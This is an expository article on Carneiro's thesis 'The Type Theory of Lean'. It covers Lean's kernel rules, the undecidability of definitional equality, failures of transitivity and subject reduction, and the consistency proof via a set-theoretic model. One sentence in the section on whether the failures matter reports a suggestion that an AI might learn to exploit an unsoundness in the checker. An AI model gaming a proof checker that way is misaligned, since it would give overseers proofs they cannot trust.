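# Mario Carneiro's "The Type Theory of Lean" and what is proved about Lean's kernel

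## What system does the thesis describe?

Lean is a proof assistant, which is a language for writing mathematics and programs together with software that checks the proofs. People rarely write a Lean proof out in full. They rely largely on tactics, which are programs that construct pieces of a proof. Tactics are complicated, and it would be hard to vouch for all of them, but they don't have to be trusted because every finished proof goes to the kernel. The kernel is a small program that contains little besides the rules of Lean's logic, and it checks the proof regardless of how it was produced. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to build their own checker, counts tactics as untrusted code for this reason.

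Users must still trust that the kernel's code follows the logic and that the logic is free of contradictions. Whether the logic is free of contradictions is a mathematical question, and it is hard even to pose when the logic exists only as a C++ program. That was roughly the situation in Lean's first years. In 2015 de Moura, Kong and colleagues presented Lean as a prover with a small trusted kernel in *The Lean Theorem Prover (system description)*, but Vaishnav (2026), in *Translating Proofs from Lean to Dedukti*, credits Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis with the first formal description of the type theory behind the Lean 3 kernel. Carneiro (2025) recalls in *Lean4Lean* that Lean's developers wanted a leaner kernel partly because of recurring news of unsoundness in Coq (now Rocq), an older proof assistant with a similar logic, and that they advertised simpler foundations as a reason to expect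 fewer such problems. Supporting that claim required a written description of the foundations, so the lack of one was a particular problem for Lean.

Carneiro wrote *The Type Theory of Lean* as a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. On 22 April 2019, Carneiro (2019), in *Type theory of Lean*, announced in the Lean community's chat that the thesis was done and linked to the text and a recorded talk. Lean 3 was then the current version. Borba (2020), in *type system*, asked for something to read on Lean's types, and another user named the thesis as the default reference. Carneiro gave the same answer to fishooter (2025), in *up-to-date definition of the formalism behind the language*, and added that a thesis by Sebastian Ullrich covers minor modifications for Lean 4.

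### Terms, types and proofs

Carneiro later restated the thesis's definitions and theorems in the slides of a talk, *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024). He starts from the λ-calculus, Alonzo Church's notation for functions, and adds each further rule when its absence causes a problem. In the λ-calculus, λx. e is the function that takes x and returns e, and f a is the function f applied to a. Computing means substituting, so (λx. e) a becomes e[a/x], the expression e with a in place of x.

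Types restrict which applications make sense. The notation e : α means that the term e has type α, so 3 : ℕ means that 3 is a natural number. If f : α → β and a : α, then f a : β. Terms usually contain variables, and Γ ⊢ e : α means that e has type α if the variables have the types assumed in the list Γ. The thesis sets out its rules with the conditions above a horizontal line and the conclusion below. At least one early reader of this format, Kupiainen (2019), asked in *The axiomatic details of Lean* what the "weird looking symbols" meant.

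In Lean, the type of a function's result may depend on the argument. For example, a function might take a number n and an element of a type T, and return a list of n copies of that element. If Vec T n is the type of lists of length n with entries from T, the result has type Vec T n, which is a different type for each n. Such a function has a dependent function type, written ∀x : α. β, where x may occur in β. Applying the function to a gives a term of type β[a/x], which is β with a substituted for x. The arrow type α → β is the special case in which x does not occur in β.

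Since types can now contain terms such as n, there is little point in keeping the two apart, and the thesis has a single grammar for both:

```
e ::= x | U_ℓ | c | e e | λx : e. e | ∀x : e. e
```

These are variables, universes, named constants, applications, functions and function types.

The system uses ∀, the logical symbol for "for all", because it treats a proposition as a type and the proofs of that proposition as the terms of the type. A proof of P → Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so λp : P. p proves that P implies P. A proof of ∀n : ℕ. P n is a function that returns a proof of P n for each number n. To check a theorem, the kernel computes the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement.

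### Universes

If types are terms, they need types of their own. A universe is a type whose members are types. The simplest design has one universe U that contains every type, including itself (U : U). But Girard's paradox, a relative of Russell's paradox in set theory, shows that every type then has a member, so every proposition has a proof, even false ones.

Lean has an infinite sequence of universes, with U₀ : U₁, U₁ : U₂ and so on. Users write Sort n for Uₙ. Prop is another name for Sort 0, the universe of propositions, and Type n is another name for Sort (n+1). The type of natural numbers belongs to Type 0, which is U₁. Each type belongs to exactly one universe, so Sort 3 is a member of Sort 4 but, as The Lean Language Reference's *Universes* notes, not of Sort 5. Coq's universes are cumulative, meaning that a type can belong to several at once, so the thesis's theorem that a term has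 essentially one type is false for Coq.

On which rung does a function type belong? Suppose α is in Uₘ and β is in Uₙ. The obvious home for ∀x : α. β is the higher of the two, and for types of data this works. Carneiro's example of where it breaks is the sentence "every natural number is even or odd". It ranges over ℕ, which is in U₁, while "n is even or n is odd" is a proposition and so in U₀. The maximum is 1, and the sentence lands among the types of data, although it is plainly a proposition. The repair is a modified maximum:

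```
imax(m, n) = 0            if n = 0
imax(m, n) = max(m, n)    otherwise
```

If α has level m and β has level n, then ∀x : α. β has level imax(m, n). A proposition quantified over a type of level 1 therefore has level imax(1, 0) = 0 and is still a proposition. Propositions can quantify over types from any universe, and even over all propositions, so their universe is called impredicative. For example, "for every proposition P, P implies P" has level imax(1, imax(0, 0)) = 0, so it is one of the propositions it quantifies over. The higher universes are predicative, which means a type there cannot quantify over its own universe.

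The grammar of levels must include imax, along with 0, successor and max, because a Lean definition may leave a level as a variable u. The level imax(2, u) is 0 if u is 0 and max(2, u) otherwise, so it can't be simplified without knowing whether u is 0. Two level expressions count as equal if they give the same number for every choice of their variables. A checker can compare expressions that contain imax by treating separately the cases where u is 0 and where u is a successor.

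### Inductive types and recursors

Functions and universes alone do not supply any numbers. Those come from inductive types, which a user declares by listing the ways to construct a member. The declaration of ℕ has two constructors, zero : ℕ and succ : ℕ → ℕ, where succ n is the number after n. From the declaration Lean generates a recursor, a constant for using members of the type. The recursor of ℕ takes

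- a family C, which assigns a type C n to each number n,
- a term z of type C zero,
- a function s that takes any n and a term of type C n to a term of type C (succ n),

and it returns a term of type C n for every n. If each C n is a proposition, this is proof by induction. If each C n is a type of data, it is definition by recursion. Two computation rules say how the recursor behaves:

```
rec C z s zero      ≡  z
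rec C z s (succ n)  ≡  s n (rec C z s n)
```

The sign ≡ stands for definitional equality, which holds by the rules of the type theory alone. Addition, for example, can be defined by recursion on m in n + m, with n as the starting value and succ as the step. The first rule gives n + zero ≡ n, and the second gives n + succ m ≡ succ (n + m). So 2 + 1 ≡ succ (2 + zero) ≡ succ 2, which is 3.

Lean also defines most of its logic with inductive types. The proposition "p and q" has one constructor, which takes a proof of each half; "p or q" has two constructors, and falsehood has none. "There exists an x with p x" has one constructor, which takes a witness x and a proof of p x. Equality is inductive too. Its only constructor, refl, proves x = x, and its recursor is the principle that whatever holds of x also holds of anything equal to x.

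Lean must reject some inductive type declarations to avoid contradictions. For example, suppose a type T had a constructor that took a function from T to a two-element type and returned a member of T. Then T would have a distinct member for every such function, which contradicts Cantor's theorem. The strict positivity rule prevents this by forbidding the new type from appearing to the left of an arrow in the type of a constructor's argument.

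### Definitional and propositional equality

The statement x = y, with the ordinary equals sign, is a proposition, and a user who wants it has to supply a proof. Definitional equality, x ≡ y, is not a statement inside the logic at all. It is a relation between terms that the checker may use without a proof, through the conversion rule:

```
if Γ ⊢ e : α and Γ ⊢ α ≡ β, then Γ ⊢ e : β
```

A term of one type counts as a term of any definitionally equal type. For example, n + 0 computes to n, so the proposition n + 0 = n is definitionally equal to n = n, and refl proves both. The proposition 0 + n = n is also true, but its proof needs induction, because the recursor is applied to the variable n, which is neither zero nor a successor, and the computation is stuck. As a result, a list of type Vec T (n + 0) is accepted as a list of type Vec T n, but a list of type Vec T (0 + n) is not accepted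 until the user invokes the theorem that 0 + n = n.

Conversion also means that checking a type can involve running a program. In an example from the Lean Language Reference's *The Type System*, the function `LengthList` takes a type and a number and returns the type of tuples with that many entries of that type. To check whether a pair of strings has type `LengthList String 2`, the checker must first evaluate the function.

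Besides the recursor rules, definitional equality includes the rule that applying λx. e to a gives e with a substituted for x, and the rule that λx. f x ≡ f. It is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, and replacing part of a term with something definitionally equal gives a definitionally equal term.

### Proof irrelevance and its price

Another rule of definitional equality, called proof irrelevance, says that if h and h′ are proofs of the same proposition, then h ≡ h′. Vaishnav shows why this is convenient with the type of natural numbers below five, whose members are pairs of a number and a proof that it is below five. Proof irrelevance makes 3 paired with one proof of 3 < 5 definitionally equal to 3 paired with any other. Typing already depends on definitional equality through conversion, and this rule makes definitional equality depend on typing, because applying the rule requires checking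 that h and h′ are proofs of the same proposition. The thesis therefore defines the two relations by mutual induction.

Without a further restriction, proof irrelevance would make the system inconsistent. For example, one proof that there is a natural number below five has 0 as its witness and another has 1, but proof irrelevance makes the two proofs definitionally equal. A function that extracted the witness from a proof would have to return equal results for both, so 0 would equal 1. Lean prevents this by limiting the recursor of "there exists" to families C of propositions, so the recursor can use a proof of existence to prove other propositions but not to compute data.

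The thesis allows recursion from some propositions into data, under the name subsingleton elimination. Its rule, which Joachim Breitner quoted in reply to Cheung (2024), in *Inductive types in Prop*, requires that the proposition have at most one constructor and that every non-recursive argument of that constructor be either a proof or a value that already appears in the type of the result. Carneiro explained in an answer to Cheval (2021), in *Eliminate propositions*, that these conditions guarantee the type would have at most one member even if it were not a proposition, so the result of a function out of it cannot depend on which proof the function receives. Falsehood, truth, "and" and equality all qualify. "Or" does not, because its two constructors record which side someone proved, and neither does "there exists", because of its witness.

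The exception for equality is used constantly, since it lets a user with a proof of a = b move data from the type C a to the type C b. The accessibility predicate, Acc, also qualifies. It holds for an element when everything below that element can be reached by well-founded recursion. Acc has one constructor, whose arguments are recursive. It lets users define functions by well-founded recursion, but it also makes definitional equality undecidable.

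### Three axioms

Lean adds three principles that do not follow from the rules so far.

Propositional extensionality says that if p and q imply each other, then p = q.

A quotient turns a type α and a relation r on it into a new type α/r in which related elements become equal. For example, the natural numbers with the relation "differs by a multiple of twelve" give the hours on a clock. A function f on α carries over to α/r if it gives equal results on related elements, and applying the new function to the class of x is definitionally equal to f x. Strictly, the axiom is only the statement that related elements have equal classes. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019), a description of Lean 3's main library, counts only two axioms because it classifies quotients as an extension of the theory.

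Choice takes a proof that a type α has a member and returns a member of α. It resembles the extraction that the restriction on recursors rules out, but it has no computation rule, so it need not return the particular member used to build the proof. Since all proofs that α is nonempty are equal, choice returns the same member for all of them. It implies the set theorist's axiom of choice, and with it the law that every proposition is true or false. However, a term containing choice may never compute to a definite value.

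In *Lean4Lean*, an extended abstract on his later verification project, Carneiro (2025) points out that the kernel by itself implements the theory without these three axioms. The thesis's main results, including its consistency proof, concern the theory with all three.

### What Carneiro set out to prove

"The Type Theory of Lean" calls its rules for typing and definitional equality, including transitivity, the ideal judgement, written Γ ⊢ e : α and Γ ⊢ e ≡ e′. The algorithmic judgement, written Γ ⊩ e : α and Γ ⊢ e ⇔ e′, approximates what Lean's checker does. It is weaker than the ideal judgement. Everything it accepts is correct by the ideal rules, but it misses some typings and equalities that those rules allow.

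About this system Carneiro set out to prove that

- no program can decide the ideal judgement, and the algorithmic one lacks both transitivity and subject reduction, the property that a term keeps its type when it is computed one step further;
- any two types of the same term are definitionally equal (unique typing), and definitionally equal function types have equal parts;
- different ways of computing the same term can be brought back together, up to differences between proofs;
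- the theory has a model in set theory, so that Lean is consistent if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, remains consistent with certain very large infinite sets added.

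## Why can no program decide definitional equality, and where does subject reduction fail?

No program can decide whether a term has a given type under Lean's ideal judgement, because Lean combines proof irrelevance with recursion from the accessibility predicate, Acc, into data. A program can decide this for Rocq, whose logic is close to Lean's. Vergo (2025), in *Can we prove the Lean type checker is undecidable in lean?*, instead attributed the problem to recursive definitions, because Lean requires them to terminate and no program can determine in general whether they do. Carneiro replied that Lean avoids this problem by rejecting any definition it can't show to terminate until the user proves termination, and checking that proof is routine.

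### Recursion on a proof that is only a variable

For a type with a relation <, the constructor of Acc is

```
intro : ∀x. (∀y. y < x → Acc y) → Acc x
```

An element x is accessible if everything below it is accessible. For the natural numbers under <, 0 is accessible because nothing is below it, so 1 is accessible, then 2, and so on. If we replace < with >, the numbers "below" 0 are the positive numbers. Then 0 is accessible only if 1 is, 1 only if 2 is, and so on without end. Lean can prove that 0 is not accessible under >.

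The recursor of Acc takes a function F, which computes the result for x from the results for everything below x. Leaving out the family C, its computation rule is

```
rec F x (intro x k)  ≡  F x k (λy. λl. rec F y (k y l))
```

Here k is the function inside the proof that x is accessible. It takes y and a proof l that y < x, and returns a proof that y is accessible. The rule applies only to a proof of the form intro x k, so one would expect the recursor to get stuck on a variable h : Acc x, just as addition gets stuck on 0 + n.

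But Carneiro defines an inverse to the constructor, which extracts k from any proof:

```
inv : Acc x → ∀y. y < x → Acc y
```

Both h and intro x (inv h) are proofs of Acc x, so proof irrelevance makes them definitionally equal. Replacing h by intro x (inv h) frees the recursor:

```
rec F x h  ≡  rec F x (intro x (inv h))
           ≡  F x (inv h) (λy. λl. rec F y (inv h y l))
```

The same replacement works on the new proof inv h y l and on each proof after it, so the recursion can unfold forever, even if h is a false assumption.

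### The halting problem inside an equation

Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every machine M, whether M eventually halts. Carneiro's argument turns this question into a definitional equality. Let P n say that M runs for at least n steps. For any particular n, a program can settle P n by running M for n steps. Now assume h₀, a proof that 0 is accessible for "greater than", and define f by recursion on accessibility so that

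```
f n h  ≡  if P n then f (n+1) (inv h (n+1) p) else 0
```

where p is the proof that n + 1 > n. The function counts upwards. Lean permits this because n + 1 is "below" n in the reversed order.

Suppose M halts after 3 steps. Then P 0, P 1, P 2 and P 3 are true and P 4 is false, so with h₁, h₂ and so on for the successive proofs,

```
f 0 h₀  ≡  f 1 h₁  ≡  f 2 h₂  ≡  f 3 h₃  ≡  f 4 h₄  ≡  0
```

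and f 0 h₀ ≡ 0 by transitivity. If M never halts, every P n is true and the unfolding never arrives at 0. So f 0 h₀ ≡ 0 holds exactly when M halts, and a program that could decide definitional equality could decide whether M halts.

Carneiro's slide states the equivalence backwards, with the equation provable if and only if P n is true for all n. This must be a slip, since f returns 0 only where P n fails. A second reason is that a program can list all possible derivations, so it will eventually confirm any definitional equality that holds, although it may search forever for one that does not. Carneiro (2018), in *unique typing*, mentions another such semi-decision procedure. A search like this can confirm that a machine halts, but no search can confirm, for every machine that runs forever, that it does. The conclusion still holds, because a program that decided whether a machine halts would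 also decide whether it runs forever.

Carneiro told Vergo that the thesis "kind of handwaves" the simulation of a machine inside definitional equality. He also said that the non-halting half of the equivalence, showing that the equation fails when M runs forever, needs "a very hard theorem". The proof requires knowing that definitional equality doesn't make everything equal. Showing that unfolding f never produces 0 isn't enough, because some other derivation might connect the two terms through different steps.

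The usual way to show that two terms are not definitionally equal is to interpret them in a model. Every derivable equation holds in the set-theoretic model for all values of the variables that satisfy the assumptions, so it is enough to find one such choice of values for which the two terms differ. Here the assumption h₀ is false, so no values satisfy it and every equation, including 0 ≡ 1, holds vacuously in the model. The proof must instead use the structure of the derivations, which the thesis's theorems on definitional inversion and Church–Rosser address.

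### How the checker loses transitivity

Lean's kernel applies the recursor of Acc when it finds a constructor at the head of the proof. It also accepts that h and intro x (inv h) are equal if a term asks it to compare them. But it doesn't go looking for a constructor form to put in place of a variable. Carneiro gave a short example of the consequence in reply to Rute (2022), in *What is the subject reduction debate?*. Let g be a function, defined by recursion on accessibility, that returns 1 for every input. With a variable h, Lean responds as follows:

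```
g x h                  ≡  g x (intro x (inv h))    accepted
g x (intro x (inv h))  ≡  1                        accepted
g x h                  ≡  1                        rejected
```

Jihyeon Kim posted a Lean 4 version in October 2025, with the same results.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite for programs that check Lean proofs, has a test of this kind, *Test "corner-cases/alg-conv-trans-acc"*, which cites the thesis and requires a checker to compare the two end terms directly. To accept, a checker would have to find the middle term by choosing, from all the proofs of a proposition, one that reduces. Unfolding anyway doesn't help, because each step makes the term larger and the process doesn't terminate. Of the 36 checkers listed, 34 reject the comparison, one ran out of time and one declined the test. The Arena's *Checker "kiota"* shows that one independent checker accepts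 each of the two steps separately and rejects only the chain. The Arena classes such tests as corner cases without an expected outcome, so neither answer counts against a checker.

Quotients cause the same failure. If α is a proposition, so is α/r, and any proof of α/r is definitionally equal to the class of some x. The computation rule for quotients should then apply to a variable, but the checker does not apply it because the variable is not written as a class. Carneiro called this "a silly oversight in the lean 3 axioms", since nobody needs the quotient of a proposition and a small change to the type of quotients would rule it out. That change would not fix the problem with Acc.

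### From transitivity to subject reduction

Suppose the checker accepts A ≡ B and B ≡ C but rejects A ≡ C for some types A, B and C. If t has type A and a proof needs a term of type C, the checker rejects t but accepts (λz : B. z) t. It compares A with B when it checks the function's argument and B with C when it checks the result, but never compares A with C. Since (λz : B. z) t reduces in one step to t, the term loses its type C when it is computed, which is a failure of subject reduction.

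The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "corner-cases/subject-reduction-redex"* uses this device, with the middle term written into the annotation of a λ. *Test "corner-cases/subject-reduction-reduct"* contains the term left after the computation step erases the annotation. Lean's released kernel accepts the annotated term and rejects the computed one, according to the Arena's results for *Checker "official"*. Of the 36 checkers, 24 accept the annotated term and 10 reject it. One of the ten is a nightly build of the official kernel, so this pair of terms no longer shows the failure in that build, although the build still rejects the direct comparison of the two ends.

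All this concerns what the checker does. The thesis claims subject reduction for the ideal judgement, where transitivity is a rule and A ≡ C follows at once. Lean occasionally rejects a correct term, but it accepts nothing false as a result, since the algorithmic judgement is weaker than the ideal one. In his slides, Carneiro describes the problem as extremely rare in practice and recommends inserting identity functions to guide the checker along the chain. The function λz : B. z above is one of these, so the workaround holds only as long as nothing reduces it.

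### A proof that computes forever

The thesis also left open strong normalization, the property that every sequence of computation steps on a well-typed term ends. Carneiro's slides list proving it as future work. Later in the same slides, the entry reads "Strong normalization is false" and cites Abel and Coquand (2020), *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality*.

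Their counterexample doesn't involve Acc. It uses recursion on equality, which turns a proof e that A = B into a function cast A B e from A to B. When the two types are the same, the function computes by the rule

```
cast A A e x  ⇝  x
```

without looking at e, since by proof irrelevance e is as good as refl. Abel and Coquand's first version assumes that all propositions are equal, which is false. Their second needs only propositional extensionality, an axiom Lean has anyway, by which any two true propositions are equal. Let T be the proposition ∀A : Prop. A → A, which is trivially true, and define

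```
δ  :=  λz. z (T → T) id z
ω  :=  λA. λa. cast (T → T) A e δ
Ω  :=  δ ω
```

In the second line a is a proof of A, so A and T → T are both true and the axiom supplies the proof e that they are equal. In the first, z is a proof of T. Since T quantifies over all propositions, z also applies to T → T, a proposition built from T itself, and this circularity drives the loop:

```
δ ω  ⇝  ω (T → T) id ω
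     ⇝  cast (T → T) (T → T) e δ ω
     ⇝  δ ω
```

Abel and Coquand wrote both versions in Lean 3.4.2, and Carneiro contributed the original Lean code for the first. The result refuted a conjecture Benjamin Werner published in 2008 about a similar theory.

Abel and Coquand point out that Ω does not threaten consistency. It is a roundabout proof of T, which also has a short proof. Proof irrelevance also lets a checker compare proofs without evaluating them, so Abel and Coquand left open whether a rule like the one for cast makes type checking itself undecidable.

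Five years later, a Lean user, Shastri (2025), adapted the loop in *Definitional well-founded recursion*. The modified Ω takes a function η on proofs and unfolds to η applied to a fresh copy of the whole term. With a suitable η, this gives an accessibility proof that produces a constructor whenever the checker evaluates it, along with another proof of the same kind for the next round, so the recursor never gets stuck. Lean then accepts refl as a proof that a function defined this way equals its own unfolding. Another user, Albert Smith, used the construction to have Lean confirm by computation that the integer square root of 10²⁰⁰ is 10¹⁰⁰.

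This bears on the algorithmic judgement, which Carneiro had described in 2022 as decidable. Shastri argued that the unfolding equation now holds by the algorithmic rules, so the thesis's undecidability proof should apply to them too, and asked Carneiro whether the judgement was decidable after all. Carneiro answered, "I don't think it is decidable", and noted that the thesis predates Abel and Coquand's counterexample, but nobody in the exchange wrote out a full proof. Carneiro thought a decidable relation was still possible if the checker never computed inside proofs but still applied the recursor to an explicit intro. Chains of such steps would then give the full ideal equality. Shastri asked why not go further and forbid recursion from Acc into data altogether. Carneiro objected that this would require huge code changes, and that an unfolding equation the kernel can't verify is different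 from one that isn't true in the theory.

### Do the failures matter?

Rute opened the 2022 discussion because a Coq user had given the failure of subject reduction as a reason for disliking Lean. The most careful statement of the objection there is quoted from Pierre-Marie Pédrot, a Coq developer who was writing about a similar defect in Coq. He wrote that if subject reduction fails, replacing part of a well-typed proposition with an equal term can make the proposition ill-typed, and the resulting error is very hard to trace. He added that users can live with a few such failures, as they do in Coq, but that a proof assistant becomes less practical the more it has.

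Several Lean users answered that they had never encountered the problem. Patrick Massot, a mathematician, had seen it only in examples built to exhibit it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's main developer, pointed out that triggering it requires a type such as Acc, which users rarely touch directly. When Arthur Paulino suggested that an AI might learn to exploit an unsoundness, de Moura repeated that there was no soundness issue here. Carneiro took the complaint somewhat more seriously and called the problem a hazard he had come near a handful of times. He had more often seen slow comparisons, where Lean checks x ≡ y and y ≡ z quickly but takes so long on x ≡ z that the user has to work around it. Restoring transitivity in principle wouldn't fix those slow comparisons.

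That November, Buzzard (2022), in *subject reduction*, relayed the views of Jon Sterling, a type theorist who had built three proof assistants. Sterling thought the defects were minor bugs that a semester's internship could fix. He didn't mind if Lean's developers had better things to do, but he objected to presenting the bugs as necessary for a practical system. He argued that when a checker doesn't reliably implement definitional equality, a user whose proof fails can't tell whether the mistake is in the proof or the kernel.

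As a fix, Sterling proposed defining accessibility propositions by recursion instead of as an inductive type, an idea he took from Gilbert, Cockx, Sozeau and Tabareau. He expected functions defined by well-founded recursion to still compute definitionally, without the drawbacks. Carneiro replied that this sounded impossible given the thesis, because such a function can simulate a Turing machine. He also asked how Acc itself could be defined by recursion, since that recursion would need its own justification. Sterling conceded that the method covers many common cases but not Acc in general.

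Carneiro was right that there is a trade-off, because the undecidability proof shows that a theory can't combine proof irrelevance, a general Acc that computes into data, and decidable equality. Sterling's complaint about unpredictability is still valid, and Carneiro's reply that the issue was low priority doesn't address it.

Giving up any of the three has a drawback. Carneiro argued that proof irrelevance makes Lean's logic behave like classical mathematics, and that recursion from Acc lets compiled programs discard the termination proof. He listed the options for Acc as turning it into data, not reducing proofs that the recursor receives, or stopping the recursor from computing at all. Chris Hughes tried the first option with the Fibonacci function. The function computed on specific numbers, but the equation fib (n+2) = fib n + fib (n+1) still didn't hold by definition. Hughes also disagreed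 that the matter was purely theoretical, arguing that people who write compilers in Lean use more complicated types than mathematicians do and benefit more from definitional equalities.

### A type theory with two settings

In *Definitional Proof Irrelevance Made Accessible*, Felicissimo, Leray and colleagues (2026) accept the trade-off and present two theories, both with proof irrelevance and an Acc that eliminates into data. In T=, the computation rule for Acc is only a propositional equality, and type checking is decidable. In T≡, the rule is definitional, which makes type checking undecidable, but every closed term of type ℕ computes to a definite number, even if its termination proof uses classical axioms.

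A conservativity theorem connects the two theories. If a statement of T= has a proof in T≡, it also has one in T=. The proof replaces each use of the definitional rule with a cast along a propositional equality and shows that terms which differ only in their casts are provably equal. A user can therefore work in T=, switch to T≡ for a single proof, and switch back. The system doesn't have to carry out the translation, since only the existence of a proof matters. Felicissimo and colleagues use a set-theoretic model to prove both theories consistent. They checked most of the development in Rocq, except for the interpretation of the syntax in the model, which they did on paper.

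They also built the switch into a modified version of Rocq and timed it. Automatic rewriting in T= took 203 seconds to prove that the greatest common divisor of 2⁹ and 2 is less than 5, while computation in T≡ took 0.002 seconds. With 2¹⁰ in place of 2⁹, the rewriting exceeded a ten-minute limit. When the exponent was a variable, full evaluation in T≡ didn't terminate, and reasoning in T= worked better.

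Felicissimo and colleagues criticise Lean's use of a limit on computation steps to stop infinite loops, because small changes to the unfolding heuristics can then break proofs that Lean used to accept. Since version 4.19, Lean has reduced the risk by making well-foundedness proofs opaque by default, so the checker doesn't compute with them unless a user asks. Moving Lean to the new design would require changing more than Acc, because both theories also replace Lean's inductive equality with observational equality, whose cast computes by examining the two types.

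## Is Lean consistent, and which proof in the thesis failed?

The thesis's result that Lean is consistent relative to set theory still stands. Its proof of unique typing and definitional inversion failed. Carneiro found the error years later while writing that proof out in Lean. Consistency doesn't depend on those two properties, but several other results do.

### Types as sets

A contradiction in Lean would be a proof of False. To show that none exists, Carneiro translates each type into a set and each term into a member of the set for its type. He writes ⟦e⟧ for the translation of e, which depends on the values of any variables in e.

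A function type ∀x : α. β becomes the set of functions that take each x in ⟦α⟧ to a member of ⟦β⟧ for that x. Propositions need different treatment. By proof irrelevance, all proofs of a proposition are equal, so its set can have at most one member, written •. The axiom of choice implies that every proposition is true or false, which leaves two possibilities:

```
⟦Prop⟧ = { ∅, {•} }
```

A false proposition is the empty set ∅, and a true one is {•}, where • stands for "the proof". So "for all n, P n" has to be {•} if P n is true for every n and ∅ otherwise, rather than a set of functions, even though Lean also uses ∀ for function types. To translate a ∀, we therefore have to know whether it forms a proposition or a type of data.

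In the model, the higher universes are stages of the set-theoretic hierarchy. V₀ is empty, each successor stage is the set of all subsets of the stage before it, and each limit stage is the union of all earlier stages. If κ₁ < κ₂ < … are inaccessible cardinals, the universe Uₙ is the stage V at κₙ.

The stages have to be this large because a universe must contain everything Lean can build from the types in it. Smaller cardinals called strong limits are enough for power sets, and ZFC proves that they exist. But the corresponding stages aren't closed under function types or inductive types, as Carneiro explained in reply to Rute (2024), in *Theory of Lean with n universes*. Suppose a universe contains types A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on that appear at later and later stages, and no stage inside the universe contains them all. A function that picks a member from each Aₙ may then lie outside the universe,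 and so may the type of all such functions. Inaccessible cardinals rule this out, because some stage inside the universe always contains every member of a family indexed by a smaller set. Inductive types can cause the same problem, since a constructor can take infinitely many earlier members as arguments.

Lean allows many forms of inductive declaration, but Carneiro didn't have to interpret each one in set theory. As Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, describe, he built the model for a fragment of Lean with a few simple types and one general kind of inductive type, the W-type, and reduced the full theory to that fragment. The members of a W-type are trees in which every downward path ends. One chooses a type α of labels and, for each label a, a type β a. A node labelled a then has one subtree for each member of β a:

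```
sup : ∀a : α. (β a → W) → W
```

Two labels are enough for the natural numbers. A "zero" node has no subtrees, and a "successor" node has exactly one. The number 2 is a successor node above a successor node above a zero node.

### The soundness theorem

Carneiro's soundness theorem connects Lean's rules to these sets:

```
if α is a proposition               then ⟦α⟧ is ∅ or {•}
if e : α and α is a proposition     then ⟦e⟧ = •
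if e : α                            then ⟦e⟧ ∈ ⟦α⟧
if e ≡ e′                           then ⟦e⟧ = ⟦e′⟧
```

Membership and equality hold for all values of the variables that satisfy the assumptions, provided there are enough inaccessible cardinals.

The proof shows that each of Lean's rules preserves these properties. For the conversion rule, suppose e : α and α ≡ β. Then ⟦e⟧ is a member of ⟦α⟧, which is the same set as ⟦β⟧, so ⟦e⟧ is a member of ⟦β⟧. Proof irrelevance holds because every proof is interpreted as •. Propositional extensionality holds because two propositions that imply each other are both interpreted as ∅ or both as {•}.

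False has no constructors, so ⟦False⟧ is the empty set. If Lean could derive e : False, then ⟦e⟧ would be a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

### How many inaccessible cardinals?

Any single proof is finite, so it uses finitely many universes and needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals. Carneiro told Rute that a proof in n universes holds in ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, give or take one or so, and that his thesis proves this. The thesis uses sequences of cardinals in which the first k are inaccessible and the rest are only strong limits. The universes above k then lack some types they should contain, but this doesn't affect a proof that never uses those universes.

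In the same discussion, François Dorais worried that the kernel might pass through a thousand universes without the user knowing. Carneiro answered that the count should include every universe in the full typing derivation, including the steps that compare types. If a kernel reported an error whenever Sort n appeared with n above 18, anything it accepted would hold in ZFC with 18 inaccessible cardinals.

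This way of counting gives high numbers for ordinary mathematics. Kevin Buzzard recalled a Lean 3 calculation in which a statement about the empty set needed five universes. That calculation had convinced him that it might be extremely difficult in practice to show that a random theorem of Mathlib, Lean's main library, is a theorem of ZFC. Carneiro expected a better count to give lower numbers, ideally zero, but called this an open research question.

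Carneiro states that Lean, with all its universes, is equiconsistent with ZFC plus the axiom "there are n inaccessible cardinals" for each number n. This means that if either theory is consistent, so is the other. The model shows that Lean is consistent if this extension of ZFC is. If Lean proved False, the derivation would need some finite number k of inaccessible cardinals, and ZFC with k of them would prove that the empty set has a member.

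This list of axioms is weaker than the single axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which is enough to prove the whole list consistent. A contradiction would use only finitely many axioms from the list. But if those axioms require at most n inaccessible cardinals, they are all true in V_κ, where κ is the (n+1)th inaccessible cardinal.

For the other direction, one has to find set theory inside type theory. Benjamin Werner did this in 1997, with an inductive type that Bresolin and Mamino restate in Lean's notation:

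```
SET : Uₙ₊₁     with the constructor     sup : ∀A : Uₙ. (A → SET) → SET
```

A set consists of a type A and a function f that assigns a set to each member of A. The values of f are the set's members, so an empty type A gives the empty set. Two sets are equal if every member of each is equal to some member of the other. With enough universes, Lean can prove the axioms of ZFC about SET, along with the existence of any given finite number of inaccessible cardinals. A contradiction in this set theory would therefore give one in Lean. Werner's type also shows that the large universes in Carneiro's model aren't excessive, since a single inductive type can hold a model of ZFC.

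Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that any consistency proof for Lean has to assume something Lean can't prove, so whether to accept the proof depends on whether to trust the set theory. In a 2018 discussion, Carneiro had the impression that most mathematicians assume large cardinals when the need arises, without dwelling on it. Buzzard objected that serious mathematicians sometimes make a special effort to stay within ZFC, and pointed to a section of a 2017 paper by Peter Scholze.

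### What unique typing is for

The thesis also states two theorems about the ideal judgement that don't mention sets:

```
Unique typing
    if e : α and e : β, then α ≡ β

Definitional inversion
    if Uₘ ≡ Uₙ, then m = n
    if (∀x : α. β) ≡ (∀x : α′. β′), then α ≡ α′ and β ≡ β′
    Uₙ ≡ (∀x : α. β) never holds
```

Unique typing and definitional inversion together ensure that a type has only one level. If α belonged to both Uₘ and Uₙ, unique typing would give Uₘ ≡ Uₙ, and definitional inversion would give m = n. In particular, nothing is both a proposition and a type of data, and the model's translation of a ∀ relies on this. This is why Carneiro originally used unique typing in the consistency proof.

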